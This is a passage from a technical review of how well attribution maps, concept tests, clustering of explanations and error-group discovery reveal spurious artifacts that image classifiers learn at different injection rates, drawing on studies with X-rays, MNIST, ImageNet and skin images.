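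Each network estimated a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray (five classes), graded arthritis from a knee X-ray (five classes) or named a dog's breed (ten classes). For each task, Adebayo and colleagues picked one class and added an artifact to all of its training images. The artifact was a small hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background. They used their spurious score to confirm that the networks trained on these images relied on the artifact and that the clean networks, trained for comparison, did not.

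The three kinds of explanation work as follows:

- *Attribution maps* differ in how they calculate each pixel's importance. The simplest map shows the gradient, which is how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. SmoothGrad averages the gradients of 50 noisy copies of the image. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a black image to the real one. Guided Backprop traces the output back through the network and keeps only the positive signals.
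- *Concept activation tests* measure how strongly a class depends on a concept that the user names, such as "wrist" or "hospital tag". The user collects images with the concept, and a linear classifier learns to separate the network's activity on them from its activity on other images. This gives a direction in the network's activity. The test, called TCAV, then measures how the score for the class changes along that direction.
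- *Training-example rankings* start from one test image and estimate how much the network's error on it would change if each training image had more weight. Adebayo and colleagues calculated this on a simpler linear model that imitated the network.

An auditor who has not thought of the tag will not test the concept "tag". Ranking the training images leads the auditor to the tagged ones only if the auditor starts from a tagged test image.

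### Known artifacts, ordinary images and false alarms

Adebayo and colleagues judged attribution maps by their visual similarity, on a scale where 1 means identical. They regard values of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. They made three comparisons:

- *Known artifact:* the map from a relying network, for an image with the artifact, against an ideal map that marks only the artifact. A high value is good.
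- *Ordinary images:* the maps from a relying network and a clean one, for the same image without the artifact. A high value is bad, because nothing in the map would alert an auditor.
- *False alarm:* the maps from a relying network and a clean one, for the same image with the artifact. A high value is again bad.

The table gives the results for hand X-rays with two of the four attribution methods.

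| Comparison | Tag, gradient | Tag, Guided Backprop | Blur, gradient | Blur, Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known artifact | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Ordinary images | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| False alarm | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

The maps usually highlight a tag that the network relies on, but they also highlight it when the network doesn't use it. A fourth comparison measures how closely the clean network's map matches the ideal map for the tag. On dog photographs, the gradient maps of clean networks matched the ideal map slightly better (0.76) than those of networks that relied on the tag (0.71). With the other three methods, the networks that relied on the tag matched better, but only by 0.02 to 0.07. The largest such gap on any task was 0.21, for Integrated Gradients on hand X-rays. An auditor who sees a tag highlighted on a map therefore learns little about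 whether the network uses it.

The results for ordinary images are harder to interpret. A similarity of 0.37 is weak on Adebayo and colleagues' own scale, so the two networks' maps do look different. Adebayo and colleagues still conclude that the methods fail to reveal an unknown artifact. That conclusion is reasonable, because an auditor usually has no clean network for comparison, and a map does not point to a tag just because it differs from a clean network's map. But the measure lacks a baseline. Two clean networks with different random starting points might produce maps that differ just as much.

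TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the user named them, and it gave no false alarms on clean networks. When the user tested only medical concepts, such as the joints and bones that a radiologist would inspect, the results did not differ significantly between clean networks and those that relied on the artifact. Adebayo and colleagues also looked at a variant that cuts images into segments and uses these as candidate concepts, so the user doesn't have to name any. The segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of the images they tried and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

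The rankings of training images revealed all three artifacts, provided that the test image had the artifact. When a network relied on the artifact, more of the top-ranked training images contained it. However, more of them also belonged to the same class as the test image, which is normally a sign of a good network, so someone who looked only at the classes would have trusted the defective network more.

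### The blur

The blur has the largest gap between how easily people notice an artifact and how easily networks learn it. Networks learned the blur well enough to pass the cut-off for reliance, but the attribution maps barely matched the blurred region (0.13 to 0.35 across all tasks and methods), and TCAV failed to detect it even when the user named it. Another table in the paper's appendix gives much higher values, 0.49 to 0.92, for what seems to be the same comparison on hand X-rays. The low values fit the paper's text, but the discrepancy makes the exact figures doubtful.

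A map can show which parts of an image a network uses, but cannot easily show which feature of those parts it uses. A blur is harder to identify this way than a tag, which has edges and a definite position, because a blur is a lack of fine detail across the whole background. A reviewer who sees scattered highlights behind a dog may think of grass or a carpet before focus. The similarity score may also exaggerate the failure, since scattered highlights look unlike a solid region even if all of them fall inside it.

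### Two hundred reviewers

Adebayo and colleagues used the dog breeds for their user study. They told a randomly chosen group of participants about possible artifacts and did not tell the rest. Participants saw a network's predictions with SmoothGrad maps, TCAV results, training-example rankings or no explanation. They then rated how likely they were to recommend the network, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and gave a reason. The table shows the median ratings.

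| Explanation | Clean network, not told | Clean network, told | Relying network, not told | Relying network, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training-example ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Participants who had not been warned did not clearly reject the network that relied on the artifact, whichever explanation they saw. Among those who had been warned, only the TCAV group clearly rejected it, with a median of 2.

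Explanations lowered unwarned participants' median rating of the relying network from 4 to 3, whichever of the three types they saw, and the paper marks all three results as statistically significant. With SmoothGrad and TCAV, participants rated the clean network one point higher than the relying one. With rankings, they gave both networks a 3, so the rankings made them more sceptical without helping them tell the two apart. An auditor whose rating drops from "probably" to "unsure" might investigate further, but has not yet found the artifact.

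The participants were not professional auditors. Of the 200, 51 were machine-learning researchers or practitioners, and 99 had limited or no familiarity with the field. Specialists might do better, especially radiologists looking at X-rays, who know which marks are not part of the anatomy. The ratings also measure willingness to recommend a network, which only indirectly reflects whether someone noticed an artifact. For example, someone could give a 3 because the dog's ears looked wrong on the map.

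### Failure at the highest possible rate

In these experiments, the artifact was injected into every example of the target class, its correlation strength was 100%, and the network relied on it strongly. The failures therefore cannot be due to the artifact being rare or weakly learned. The median rating from unwarned reviewers with these explanations never reached rejection, so no injection rate would meet a detection threshold based on that criterion.

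Which images the auditor has probably matters more than how often the artifact appears. The comparison on ordinary images assumes that the auditor has no image with the artifact, which is also why Grad-CAM missed the red square that Bacha and George planted. An auditor with the contaminated training set could look through the pre-puberty X-rays and see the same tag on every one without any explanation method, though the blur would be harder to notice.

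The experiments show that an artifact can go undetected even when it appears often and the network relies on it strongly. They test only one rate, so they cannot show how detection changes as an artifact becomes rarer, or whether networks learn artifacts at rates too low for tools to detect them.

### Explainer Divergence Scores

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that these measures are hard to interpret and cannot be compared between kinds of explanation. To show this, they constructed artificial attribution maps for a task with two simple shapes and a stripe. The ideal maps marked exactly what the network used, and the worthless ones were pure noise. On the measure for known artifacts, the ideal maps scored 1.000 and the noise scored 0.965. On the measure for ordinary images, the ideal maps scored 0.991 and the noise scored 0.996.

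The objection is strongest for simple images like these. Adebayo and colleagues' values for known artifacts range from 0.13 to 0.88, so their scale did separate good maps from bad ones on X-rays and photographs. But unlike Cardozo and colleagues' alternative, it has no value that means "no information".

Cardozo and colleagues replace the human reviewer with a classifier that receives one explanation at a time and guesses whether the network behind it relies on the artifact. The Explainer Divergence Score is the share of correct guesses on networks and images the classifier has not seen, so 0.5 is chance. The classifier's error could in theory also give the statistical distance between the two sets of explanations, but the classifiers were not accurate enough for this, so the paper reports accuracy instead. Noise scored 0.51 and the ideal maps 0.82. Even ideal maps cannot reach 1.0, because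 both networks use the shape when an image comes from another class and has no stripe.

For the real test, they trained 100 networks that relied on the artifact and 100 clean ones for each of three artifacts: a square in the corner, a vertical stripe and noise over the whole image. They used 70 of each kind to train the classifier and the other 30 to test it. The images came from two collections of computer-generated shapes, dSprites and 3dshapes.

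| Artifact and collection | Integrated Gradients | Training-example ranking | Concept extraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square, dSprites | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| Stripe, dSprites | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Noise, dSprites | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Square, 3dshapes | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Stripe, 3dshapes | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| Noise, 3dshapes | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.57 |

Every score is above chance, most surprisingly for maps of images that come from other classes and lack the artifact. A person can see nothing wrong with these maps, but on 3dshapes the classifier still used them to recognise networks that rely on the artifact at least 98% of the time. Learning an artifact for one class evidently changes how a network handles images from other classes.

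The result shows that explanations of ordinary images can contain a trace of an unknown artifact, but not that an auditor could find the artifact. The classifier learned from 140 networks labeled by whether they relied on this particular artifact, and anyone who could assemble such a collection would already know what to look for. A fairer test of discovery would train the classifier on networks with squares and stripes and test it on networks with noise.

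The score may also reflect exposure to the artifact rather than reliance on it. The clean networks never saw the artifact in training, so the classifier could succeed by detecting exposure alone. A third group of networks, trained with the artifact spread evenly over all classes, would distinguish exposure from reliance.

Even a high score can be of limited use in an audit. If 5% of networks relied on an artifact, and a classifier were right 80% of the time both for those networks and for clean ones, only about one in six of its alarms would be correct. Using several maps from the same network would help only to the extent that their errors are independent.

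Cardozo and colleagues did not test human reviewers, so their results do not contradict Adebayo and colleagues' claim about people. But Adebayo and colleagues' claim about the explanations is too broad, because the maps contain information that a reviewer cannot see.

### Maps that follow the image instead of the network

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) included the missing group of networks in *Feature salience*. They trained classifiers on 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs under three conditions. A translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats in the first condition, on 50% of each in the second, and on none in the third. The first two conditions have the same injection rate, 50% of the dataset, and differ only in how strongly the watermark correlates with the class.

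The networks in the first condition used the watermark. Their score for separating cats from dogs (the area under the ROC curve) was 0.92 on similar test images and 0.79 when the watermark was equally common in both classes. Networks from the second condition scored 0.89 on both sets of test images.

Clark and colleagues then measured how much importance five attribution methods assigned to the watermarked area compared with the average for the image. Whatever the network had learned, the area's importance was about twice the average if the test image had the watermark and about equal to the average if it did not. The watermark's presence in the test image explained 45% to 67% of the variation in importance, depending on the method. Whether the watermark had been informative or evenly spread in training explained only 2% to 3%. The methods assigned it the most importance in networks trained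 without any watermarks.

The maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that does not use the network at all. Clark and colleagues also reversed the numerical coding of brightness, so that dark pixels had high values. The pictures stayed the same and the networks performed equally well, but two of the five methods now gave the watermark less importance than its surroundings. If the maps follow edges and pixel values, that may also help explain why they did so badly on the blur, which removes edges.

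Deconvolution, an older method, did better in a second experiment, in which the artifact was the brightness of the whole image. It gave brightness extra importance in unusually dark or bright pictures only if brightness had predicted the class in training. For four other methods, the importance of brightness rose with the brightness of the test picture.

These results cast doubt on a well-known success, in which attribution maps led researchers to a copyright tag on about 20% of the horse images in a training set. The network did rely on the tag, but a map might well have highlighted it even if the network had ignored it. The maps were still useful because they drew attention to the tag, and the researchers could then test its effect by other means.

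Clark and colleagues ignored whether a pixel counted for or against a class, and a map that keeps this information might separate the conditions better. They also reduced each map to one number, while Cardozo and colleagues' classifier used the whole map. The correlation strength was only 80%, so a network that depends more on the artifact might show a larger difference.

### Tests that vary the injection rate

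Few tests of explanations vary how often the artifact appears. Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, trained networks to distinguish horses from zebras and varied the share of zebra pictures with a watermark in a random corner. They averaged each attribution map over named parts of the picture, such as the mane, the hooves and the watermark, and ranked the parts by importance, with 1 the most important. With 25% of the pictures watermarked, the watermark already had an average rank of about 2.3. At higher rates its rank rose only to about 1.5, while the associated change in accuracy grew from 3.6% to 50%.

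The ranking thus singled out the watermark at a rate where accuracy had hardly changed. However, "watermark" was already on the list of parts, so the test shows only that the method can confirm a suspicion. The nearly constant rank could also mean that the maps mainly follow salience, and only the rank in networks trained without the watermark could rule that out.

In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled sweep of artifact rates and checked for false alarms. They added the dark frame of a microscope lens to between 0% and 90% of the melanoma pictures in a collection of skin images, and trained one network at each of ten rates. Their method measures how a layer's activity varies across a set of audit images and divides that variation among all the named concepts and the correct label. When two concepts overlap, the method assigns the shared variation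 to the stronger one, so an artifact that merely accompanies melanoma receives little.

The microscope frame's share of the importance in the network's output rose from about 0% to 43% across the ten networks. For the clean network, it stayed below 1% in the last two layers, even on audit images where the frame's correlation with melanoma was 0.94. Linear probes, which only test whether a concept can be read from the network's activity, assigned the frame up to 12% of the importance even though this network had not learned it. The directions used in concept activation tests (TCAV) also gave it substantial importance. Adebayo and colleagues had found no false alarms with TCAV, perhaps because they did not build such strong correlations into their audit images.

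With a cut-off just above 1%, these results could give a detection threshold for a named artifact. But the lowest nonzero rate was 10% of the class, and Yang and colleagues' networks responded to a strong noise pattern that appeared in less than 0.1% of a class. The sweep therefore does not cover the rates at which a gap between learning and detection would matter most.

Tests that require the method to supply the concept are even rarer. In *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026), the networks learned four of five planted sounds as shortcuts, and the method clearly identified three of those four with no false alarms.

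Rane and colleagues' method cannot find an artifact that nobody has named, but it measures how much of the variation in a network's output the named concepts leave unexplained. For a network that estimates age from brain scans, 30 concepts and the person's true age left about 22% unexplained. An unknown artifact could account for some of that share, as could named concepts that the network uses nonlinearly.

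## Whether clustering finds artifacts at low rates

Someone who inspects attribution maps one at a time may never come across an image with the artifact. *Spectral Relevance Analysis* (SpRAy), which Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced in 2019, instead compares the maps of all images in a class and sorts them into groups. If a network recognises most horses by their shape and the rest by a copyright tag, the maps should form two groups, and the user can find the tag by looking at the second. Anders and colleagues later automated more of the method so that it could handle ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

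### How Spectral Relevance Analysis works

The auditor takes one class at a time and goes through five steps:

1. Compute an attribution map for every image in the class. Anders and colleagues use layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the network's output score back through the layers and divides it among the inputs that contributed to it.
2. Link each map to its nearest neighbours, the few maps that resemble it most. The result is a graph with one point per image.
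3. Embed the graph. A matrix called the graph Laplacian summarises the links, and its first few eigenvectors give each image a short list of coordinates. Images with many links between them get similar coordinates.
4. Cluster the coordinates with an ordinary clustering algorithm, usually several times with different numbers of clusters.
5. Score the class by its *separability*, which compares the distances between clusters with the spread inside them, averaged over all the clusterings. The classes with the highest scores come first for inspection.

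In the 2019 version, the user did most of the last step by hand, reading the number of clusters from the eigenvalues. Both versions still need a person to inspect the clusters and decide whether they show an artifact.

The published formula for separability counts the centre of each cluster once, however many images the cluster contains. A small, distant cluster can therefore raise the score as much as a large one. This helps find rare artifacts, as long as they form a cluster, but it also gives high scores to any small group of unusual images.

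### Why the number of images matters

The second step makes very small groups hard to isolate. Suppose each map is linked to four neighbours. If only four images carry the artifact, each can link to just three others that carry it, so its fourth link must go to an ordinary image. With three such images, half of their links go to ordinary images, and with one, all four do. A group therefore needs at least five images, one more than the number of neighbours, to separate completely.

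| Neighbours per map | Smallest separate group | Share of a class of 500 | Share of a class of 1,300 | Share of a class of 6,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 images | 1% | 0.4% | 0.08% |
| 10 | 11 images | 2.2% | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| 30 | 31 images | 6.2% | 2.4% | 0.5% |

The last two columns roughly match the class sizes of ImageNet and MNIST. A group of the minimum size may still fail to separate, because some of its images' nearest neighbours may be ordinary images. However, a few links outside the group do not necessarily hide it, because the embedding depends on the proportion of links that cross between groups.

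That proportion also puts small groups at a disadvantage. Five images with four links each have 20 links, so two links to outsiders make up 10%. For 600 pictures of horses in the same pose, which have 2,400 links, 24 links to outsiders make up only 1%. A user who keeps one or two eigenvectors may therefore see the pose and miss the artifact. Using fewer neighbours lowers the minimum group size, but it breaks the ordinary images into more small groups that someone has to inspect.

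Clustering can also fail when an artifact is too common. If every image in the class carries the artifact and the network uses it every time, there may be no second group to find. The networks of Adebayo and colleagues are an example, because every training image of one class had a planted artifact. If 99% of the images carry the artifact, clustering can at best isolate the 1% without it, and the auditor would then have to notice what those few images lack.

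### Coloured digits at 20% of one class

Anders and colleagues tested the method on ten versions of MNIST. In each version, they coloured about 20% of the images of one digit and left all the others white. The injection rate was about 2% of the dataset, or roughly 1,200 images, and the correlation strength was 100%. They trained one network per version and tested how much it relied on the colour by colouring every validation image. For the clustering, they used four neighbours, two eigenvectors and two clusters.

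The maps separated clearly for six of the ten digits. For five of these (0, 3, 6, 7 and 9), the network relied heavily on the colour. Its accuracy on coloured images was below 30%, and it often answered with the digit that had been coloured in training. For 2 and 4, the network had hardly learned the colour, and the separability score was correctly low.

The method clearly missed the artifact for the digit 8. The network often mistook other coloured digits for an 8, but the separability score was close to zero. The digit 1 had a high score even though the network confused comparatively few coloured images. The score for 5 was also lower than for the six separated digits, but the paper doesn't discuss this case. It shows the scores only in a chart, without exact values.

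The same injection rate therefore led to very different amounts of reliance. The cause cannot be identified from this experiment, because the digit, the colour and the random starting point all varied between networks. Colour also caused errors that did not come from reliance on the artifact. All ten networks were less accurate on coloured images than on clean ones, where they scored 98% to 99%, and the wrong answers of the network trained with coloured 2s did not favour 2.

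Anders and colleagues do not report separability scores for networks trained without any colour, so their experiment gives no false-alarm rate. They also tested only one injection rate. Delzer and Bender used a higher rate, colouring half of the zeros red. The maps of the zeros formed two distinct clusters, one for colour and one for shape.

### Outliers in the network's activations

Spectral signatures, the backdoor detector of Tran and colleagues, also looks for a group within a class, but it uses the network's activations instead of attribution maps. If the images with one label have the average activation a̅ and vary most along the direction v, the outlier score of an image with activation a is

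score = ((a − a̅) · v)².

The defender removes the images with the highest scores and retrains the network. As the first section described, this ranking was perfect for a backdoor but almost random for a Clever Hans patch on a quarter of the airplanes. If the ranking were completely random, the 1,250 highest-scoring airplanes would include about 310 with the patch and about 940 clean ones.

Anders and colleagues point out that the patch is redundant in a real airplane, so patched airplanes may lie close to the others in the activations. The injection rates also differed between the two cases, but the large difference in detection probably comes mainly from how far apart the patched and unpatched images lie. If a share ε of the images with one label carries the patch, and the average activations of the two groups are a distance Δ apart, the difference between the groups adds ε(1 − ε)Δ² to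 the variance. The factor ε(1 − ε) is 0.19 for the Clever Hans patch and 0.25 for the backdoor, where slightly more than half of the images labelled "airplane" were patched. If Δ had been equal, the Clever Hans patch would have added about three-quarters as much variance as the backdoor.

However, the perfect score is hard to reconcile with the stated backdoor rate. If slightly more than half of the images carry the patch, the average lies closer to them than to the clean images, so the clean images should on average get higher outlier scores. At that rate, the ranking could be perfect only if the patched images lay on both sides of the clean ones. Alternatively, fewer images with that label may have carried the patch than the description implies. In that case, the backdoor may even have been rarer among the "airplanes" than the Clever Hans patch, and the rate would be an even weaker explanation.

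The network was also unusually weak. It had two convolutional blocks, was trained for only five passes through the data, and classified fewer than half of the clean validation images correctly. A better network might represent the patch differently. The experiment shows that the method can fail when the patch appears in 25% of a class's images, but it does not give a detection threshold.

### Ten exceptions among 500 images

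The most detailed test of clustering with small groups comes from Delzer and Bender. They wanted to correct networks that rely on artifacts, and many correction methods need to know which images carry the artifact. They therefore tried to recover this information with Spectral Relevance Analysis, using ResNet-18 networks trained from scratch on five datasets:

- *Squares* has synthetic images in which the brightness of a small red square determines the class. The artifact is the brightness of the background.
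- *CelebA Smiling* has portraits of smiling and unsmiling people, with a watermark whose opacity is the artifact.
- *CelebA Blond* has portraits of people with and without blond hair. The artifact is the person's gender.
- *Camelyon17* has microscope images of tissue with and without breast cancer. The artifact is a colour cast that differs between two hospitals.
- *Follicles* has microscope images of ovarian follicles at two stages of growth. The artifact is the size of the follicle, which occurs naturally.

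For the first four datasets, they selected 1,000 training and validation images in two ways. In the symmetric version, the artifact had one value in 98% of the first class and the opposite value in 98% of the second, which left ten exceptions among the 500 images of each class. In the asymmetric version, the first class was split evenly between the two values, and the second again had ten exceptions. The test set was separate and much larger.

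The table gives the results for the smaller group in each class. The last column is calculated from the percentages in the paper.

| Dataset and class | True size of the smaller group | Images assigned to it | Correctly assigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric, first class | 10 of 500 | 10 | 10 |
| Squares, symmetric, second class | 10 of 500 | 11 | 9 |
| Squares, asymmetric, second class | 10 of 500 | 9 | 9 |
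| Smiling, symmetric, first class | 10 of 500 | 30 | 6 |
| Smiling, symmetric, second class | 10 of 500 | 12 | 7 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric, second class | 10 of 500 | 11 | 8 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric, second class | 10 of 500 | 11 | 9 |
| Follicles, first class | 125 of 526 | 92 | 70 |
| Follicles, second class | 114 of 774 | 145 | 92 |

They obtained no usable labels for either version of Blond, for the asymmetric version of Smiling or for the first class of symmetric Camelyon17. The tables show the failure on asymmetric Smiling, although the text attributes it to the symmetric version. The Follicles figures are also less certain, because the group sizes do not match the paper's description of the dataset.

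These numbers, many of which look good for groups of ten, come from clusters that Delzer and Bender drew by hand, so they do not measure automatic discovery. Clustering algorithms almost never produced usable labels, and only one of the four (DBSCAN) occasionally came close. Delzer and Bender suspect that the algorithms could not handle such unequal groups. They drew the clusters on two-dimensional plots of the images after trying many settings. They knew which artifact to look for, and they doubt that someone without this knowledge could have reached the same results.

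The ten images also differ from a planted artifact on 2% of a class. In the symmetric datasets, each value of the artifact occurs in half of all images and predicts the right class 98% of the time. The ten images are exceptions where the artifact points to the wrong class. A network can fit them only by using other features or memorising them, so their attribution maps may look unusual. An artifact on 2% of correctly labelled dogs points to the same class as the other features, so the maps for those images may stand out less.

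The asymmetric Camelyon17 data are consistent with this explanation. The clustering found nine of the ten exceptions in the second class. In the first class, where the two colour casts were equally common, it labelled only about two-thirds of the images correctly, compared with half for guessing, so equal group sizes did not make the artifact easy to find. On Squares, it labelled about 99% of the images in the evenly divided class correctly.

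### Complex artifacts and unexpected clusters

Delzer and Bender found that the labels became less accurate as the artifact became more complex. Background brightness is a single property, while gender in a portrait involves many details, such as hair, make-up and the shape of the chin, so images in the same group may have very different attribution maps. The watermark in Smiling was also harder to find than expected. It appeared on every image with an opacity anywhere between 0% and 100%, so there was no natural boundary between the groups.

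Weak reliance on the artifact cannot explain all of the clustering failures. Clustering yielded no usable labels for the network trained on the asymmetric version of Smiling, even though that network classified only 1% of its worst test group correctly. The networks for Blond relied less on the artifact, with about 40% accuracy in their worst groups, which may have contributed to the failure there.

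Sometimes the clusters picked out a feature other than the planned artifact. In Camelyon17, a few images from one hospital had a black bar over part of the picture, and in the symmetric version these all happened to be in the first class. The clustering isolated the bar instead of the colour cast. In Blond, the clusters often followed the background colour. Delzer and Bender count these cases as failures because they wanted labels for the planned artifact, but finding the bar might be useful to an auditor. No one tested whether the networks relied on the bar.

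The choice of network layer had the largest effect on the labels. For Squares, attribution maps from an intermediate layer separated the groups better than maps from the second-to-last layer. The other datasets usually needed one of the deepest layers. Maps that looked clear to a person did not reliably produce better clusters. An auditor who does not know the artifact would have trouble telling which of many plots to trust.

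### Watermarks, tags and sticking plasters

The best-known natural case is the copyright tag on horse photographs in PASCAL VOC, a collection of everyday pictures in 20 classes. The tag was on about 20% of the horse images, the same share as the colour in the MNIST experiment. The class has only a few hundred pictures, so the tag was on several dozen images, compared with 1,200 in the MNIST experiment. The tag was always in a corner, which makes attribution maps easy to compare. Clustering found the tag at 20%, but this does not show how much rarer the tag could have been and still been found.

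Anders and colleagues found a watermark in Chinese characters across the centre of ImageNet pictures of cartons. When they added it to validation images of 100 classes, the network made more mistakes, and further training with the watermark spread over all classes reduced this effect. The network had evidently learned to rely on the watermark. However, they do not report what share of the carton pictures contained it, so the case does not help establish how often an artifact must appear before a network learns it or before tools detect it.

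Other clusters showed artifacts that hardly affected the network. Many pictures of cartons and other goods have a small Alibaba watermark in the lower right corner, but adding it to validation images had little effect. Anders and colleagues suggest that the usual cropping of training images often removed it. A watermark on pictures of garbage trucks also had a slight effect, even though the attribution maps highlighted it. In the class "stole" (a kind of shawl), one cluster contained a few pictures with rounded corners, and adding rounded corners to images barely changed the results.

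In these cases, clustering revealed an artifact that the network hardly used, which is the reverse of the gap that this report examines. The rounded corners are a weaker example than they seem, because every picture with them showed the same person in the same blue stole. The maps may have formed a cluster because the photographs were almost identical. Similarly, the class "laptop" got one of the highest separability scores because it contains many rendered pictures of the same laptop lid from the same angle. Such near-copies are easier to cluster than a watermark on varied photographs.

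Anders and colleagues also checked how well separability predicted visible artifacts. They inspected the 20 ImageNet classes with the highest scores, the 20 with the lowest and 63 chosen at random. Among the 20 highest, the score ranked classes with an artifact above those without one fairly well. Among the random classes, the ranking was no better than chance, and some of the lowest-scoring classes also contained artifacts. It is therefore useful to inspect high-scoring classes, but a low score is no evidence that a class is free of artifacts.

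The third natural example comes from ISIC 2019, a collection of skin images in which colourful sticking plasters appear only beside harmless moles. Anders and colleagues describe this artifact as already known, so the example does not test whether a method can discover it. They estimated the direction that represents plasters in the network's activations and added it to the activations of all images. When they did this at a deep layer, the average predicted probability of a harmless mole rose from 0.51 to 0.94. This suggests that the network relies heavily on the plasters, but adding a direction to the activations may have a stronger effect than a real plaster. Anders and colleagues do not state what share of the mole images contain a plaster.

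### Relevant subspaces

Clustering assigns each image to one group, but a network may use several features of the same image. In *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022), Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues divide the explanation instead of the images. They look for subspaces, or sets of directions in a layer's activations, that contribute most to the network's output. Each subspace gets its own attribution map. For a picture classified as "basketball", four subspaces roughly separated the court, the players' clothes, their faces and the ball.

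Their simpler method, principal relevant component analysis, resembles ordinary principal component analysis but searches for relevance instead of variance. Let a be the activations for an image and c a vector that describes how strongly the output responds to each activation. For a single direction u of length 1, the method maximises the average of

(u · a)(u · c)

over a set of images, usually from one class. A direction in which the activations vary a lot gets a low value if the network ignores it. A second method, disentangled relevant subspace analysis, extracts several subspaces at once so that each captures a different pattern.

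This calculation, which is not from the paper, illustrates how the injection rate affects the measure. Suppose an artifact has its own direction, appears in a share q of a class's images and contributes r to the output whenever it appears. Its average relevance is then qr. Unlike the variance, which is proportional to q(1 − q), this value does not fall to zero when every image has the artifact. The method could therefore reveal an artifact present in 100% of a class, where clustering has no second group to find.

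Ranking features by average relevance can miss rare artifacts. An artifact that adds 2 points to the output but appears on only 1% of the images has an average relevance of 0.02. A proper feature that adds 1 point on every image has an average of 1, which is 50 times as high. The artifact would probably be far down the list and difficult to separate from the other features.

Chormai and colleagues present finding and removing Clever Hans artifacts as one use of their method. Tests of removal often add an artifact to a share of the test images. Anders and colleagues, for instance, coloured 0%, 50% or 100% of the test digits to check whether they had made a network ignore the colour. These shares determine how severe the test is, but they are not injection rates, because the training data stay the same. A method that works when half of the test images are contaminated may have needed many more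 or far fewer contaminated images in training.

### Rates below 2% of a class

Neither Anders and colleagues nor Delzer and Bender varied the injection rate in steps. In their clustering experiments, Clever Hans artifacts confined to a single class appear in 20% or 50% of that class. The groups of ten images make up 2% of a class, but they are exceptions to a common artifact, and people outlined them by hand. Neither study planted an artifact in less than 2% of a class.

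Yang and colleagues tested learning at much lower rates. Three MNIST images with strong noise, about 0.05% of a class, could be enough to shift a network's probabilities. A graph that links each map to four neighbours cannot completely separate three images, so clustering would very likely miss them.

The outcome is less predictable between 10 and 100 images, or about 0.2% to 2% of an MNIST class. In this range, Yang and colleagues began to see wrong answers as well as shifted probabilities, and the groups of artifact images are large enough for a four-neighbour graph to separate. To test whether clustering works there, someone would have to plant the same artifact in 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 images of a class, then measure on the same networks how much they rely on the artifact and whether clustering finds it. Clean networks would need the same analysis, because a class of 6,000 images is likely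 to contain many small clusters unrelated to the artifact.

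## Whether error-group discovery finds weak correlations

The clustering methods in the previous section compare how a network uses different images, whether or not it classifies them correctly. Error-group discovery starts with the network's mistakes on labelled evaluation images and looks for something the misclassified images have in common. For example, a network that recognises waterbirds by the water tends to misclassify landbirds photographed over water. If a method groups those pictures together, an auditor can see what they share.

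These methods depend on *conflicting images*, in which the artifact points to the wrong class. As an artifact's correlation with a class gets stronger, the network relies on it more and misclassifies a larger share of the conflicting images, but there are fewer of them.

### How Domino forms groups

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *DOMINO*, introduced a widely used method of this kind. It has three steps:

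1. *Embed.* A pretrained network turns each evaluation image into a list of numbers, its embedding. For ordinary photographs this network is CLIP, which learned from 400 million pairs of images and texts to give a picture and a matching description similar embeddings. Domino shortens long embeddings to 128 numbers.
2. *Group.* A mixture model sorts the images into groups, using their embeddings, their true labels and the audited network's predictions.
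3. *Describe.* Domino averages the embeddings in a group, subtracts the average for the group's most common class and finds the phrase whose embedding best matches the difference.

The mixture model assumes that each image i belongs to one group j. In each group, the embeddings z follow a bell curve, and the labels y and predictions ŷ have their own probabilities. The model treats the three as independent within a group. Fitting it means maximising

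Σᵢ log Σⱼ πⱼ · Pⱼ(zᵢ) · Pⱼ(yᵢ)^γ · Pⱼ(ŷᵢ)^γ,

where πⱼ is the group's share of the images and γ sets how much labels and predictions count compared with the embedding. Eyuboglu and colleagues set γ to 10, which gives errors a great deal of weight. Suppose that in one group 90% of the labels are "landbird" and 90% of the predictions are "waterbird", while in another both are evenly split. A landbird misclassified as a waterbird fits the first group 3.2 times as well on its label and prediction alone. Raising this to the tenth power makes it about 127,000 times.

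Domino fits 25 groups and ranks them by the difference between their labels and predictions, summed over the classes. The first group in the example scores 1.6 out of a possible 2. A group with equal numbers of misclassified landbirds and misclassified waterbirds would score zero, even if every prediction in it were wrong. To discourage such mixtures, Domino starts fitting with groups that each contain almost entirely one combination of label and prediction.

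*Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) introduced PlaneSpot, which works on one class at a time. It uses the audited network's own activations instead of CLIP, reduces them to two dimensions, adds the network's confidence as a third and clusters the result. It then ranks the clusters by error rate multiplied by number of errors.

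*FACTS* (Yenamandra, Ramesh and colleagues, 2023) adds a step before the search by training a second network that is meant to rely more heavily on artifacts. FACTS then fits a separate mixture model for each class, using CLIP embeddings and the second network's full output scores.

### Too few errors at either end

Suppose an auditor has 2,000 evaluation images, 5% of which carry an artifact that predicts the class 99% of the time. Of the 100 images with the artifact, about one conflicts with the rule, and there is a 37% chance that none does. More generally, the expected number of errors due to the artifact is

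n · a · (1 − p) · e,

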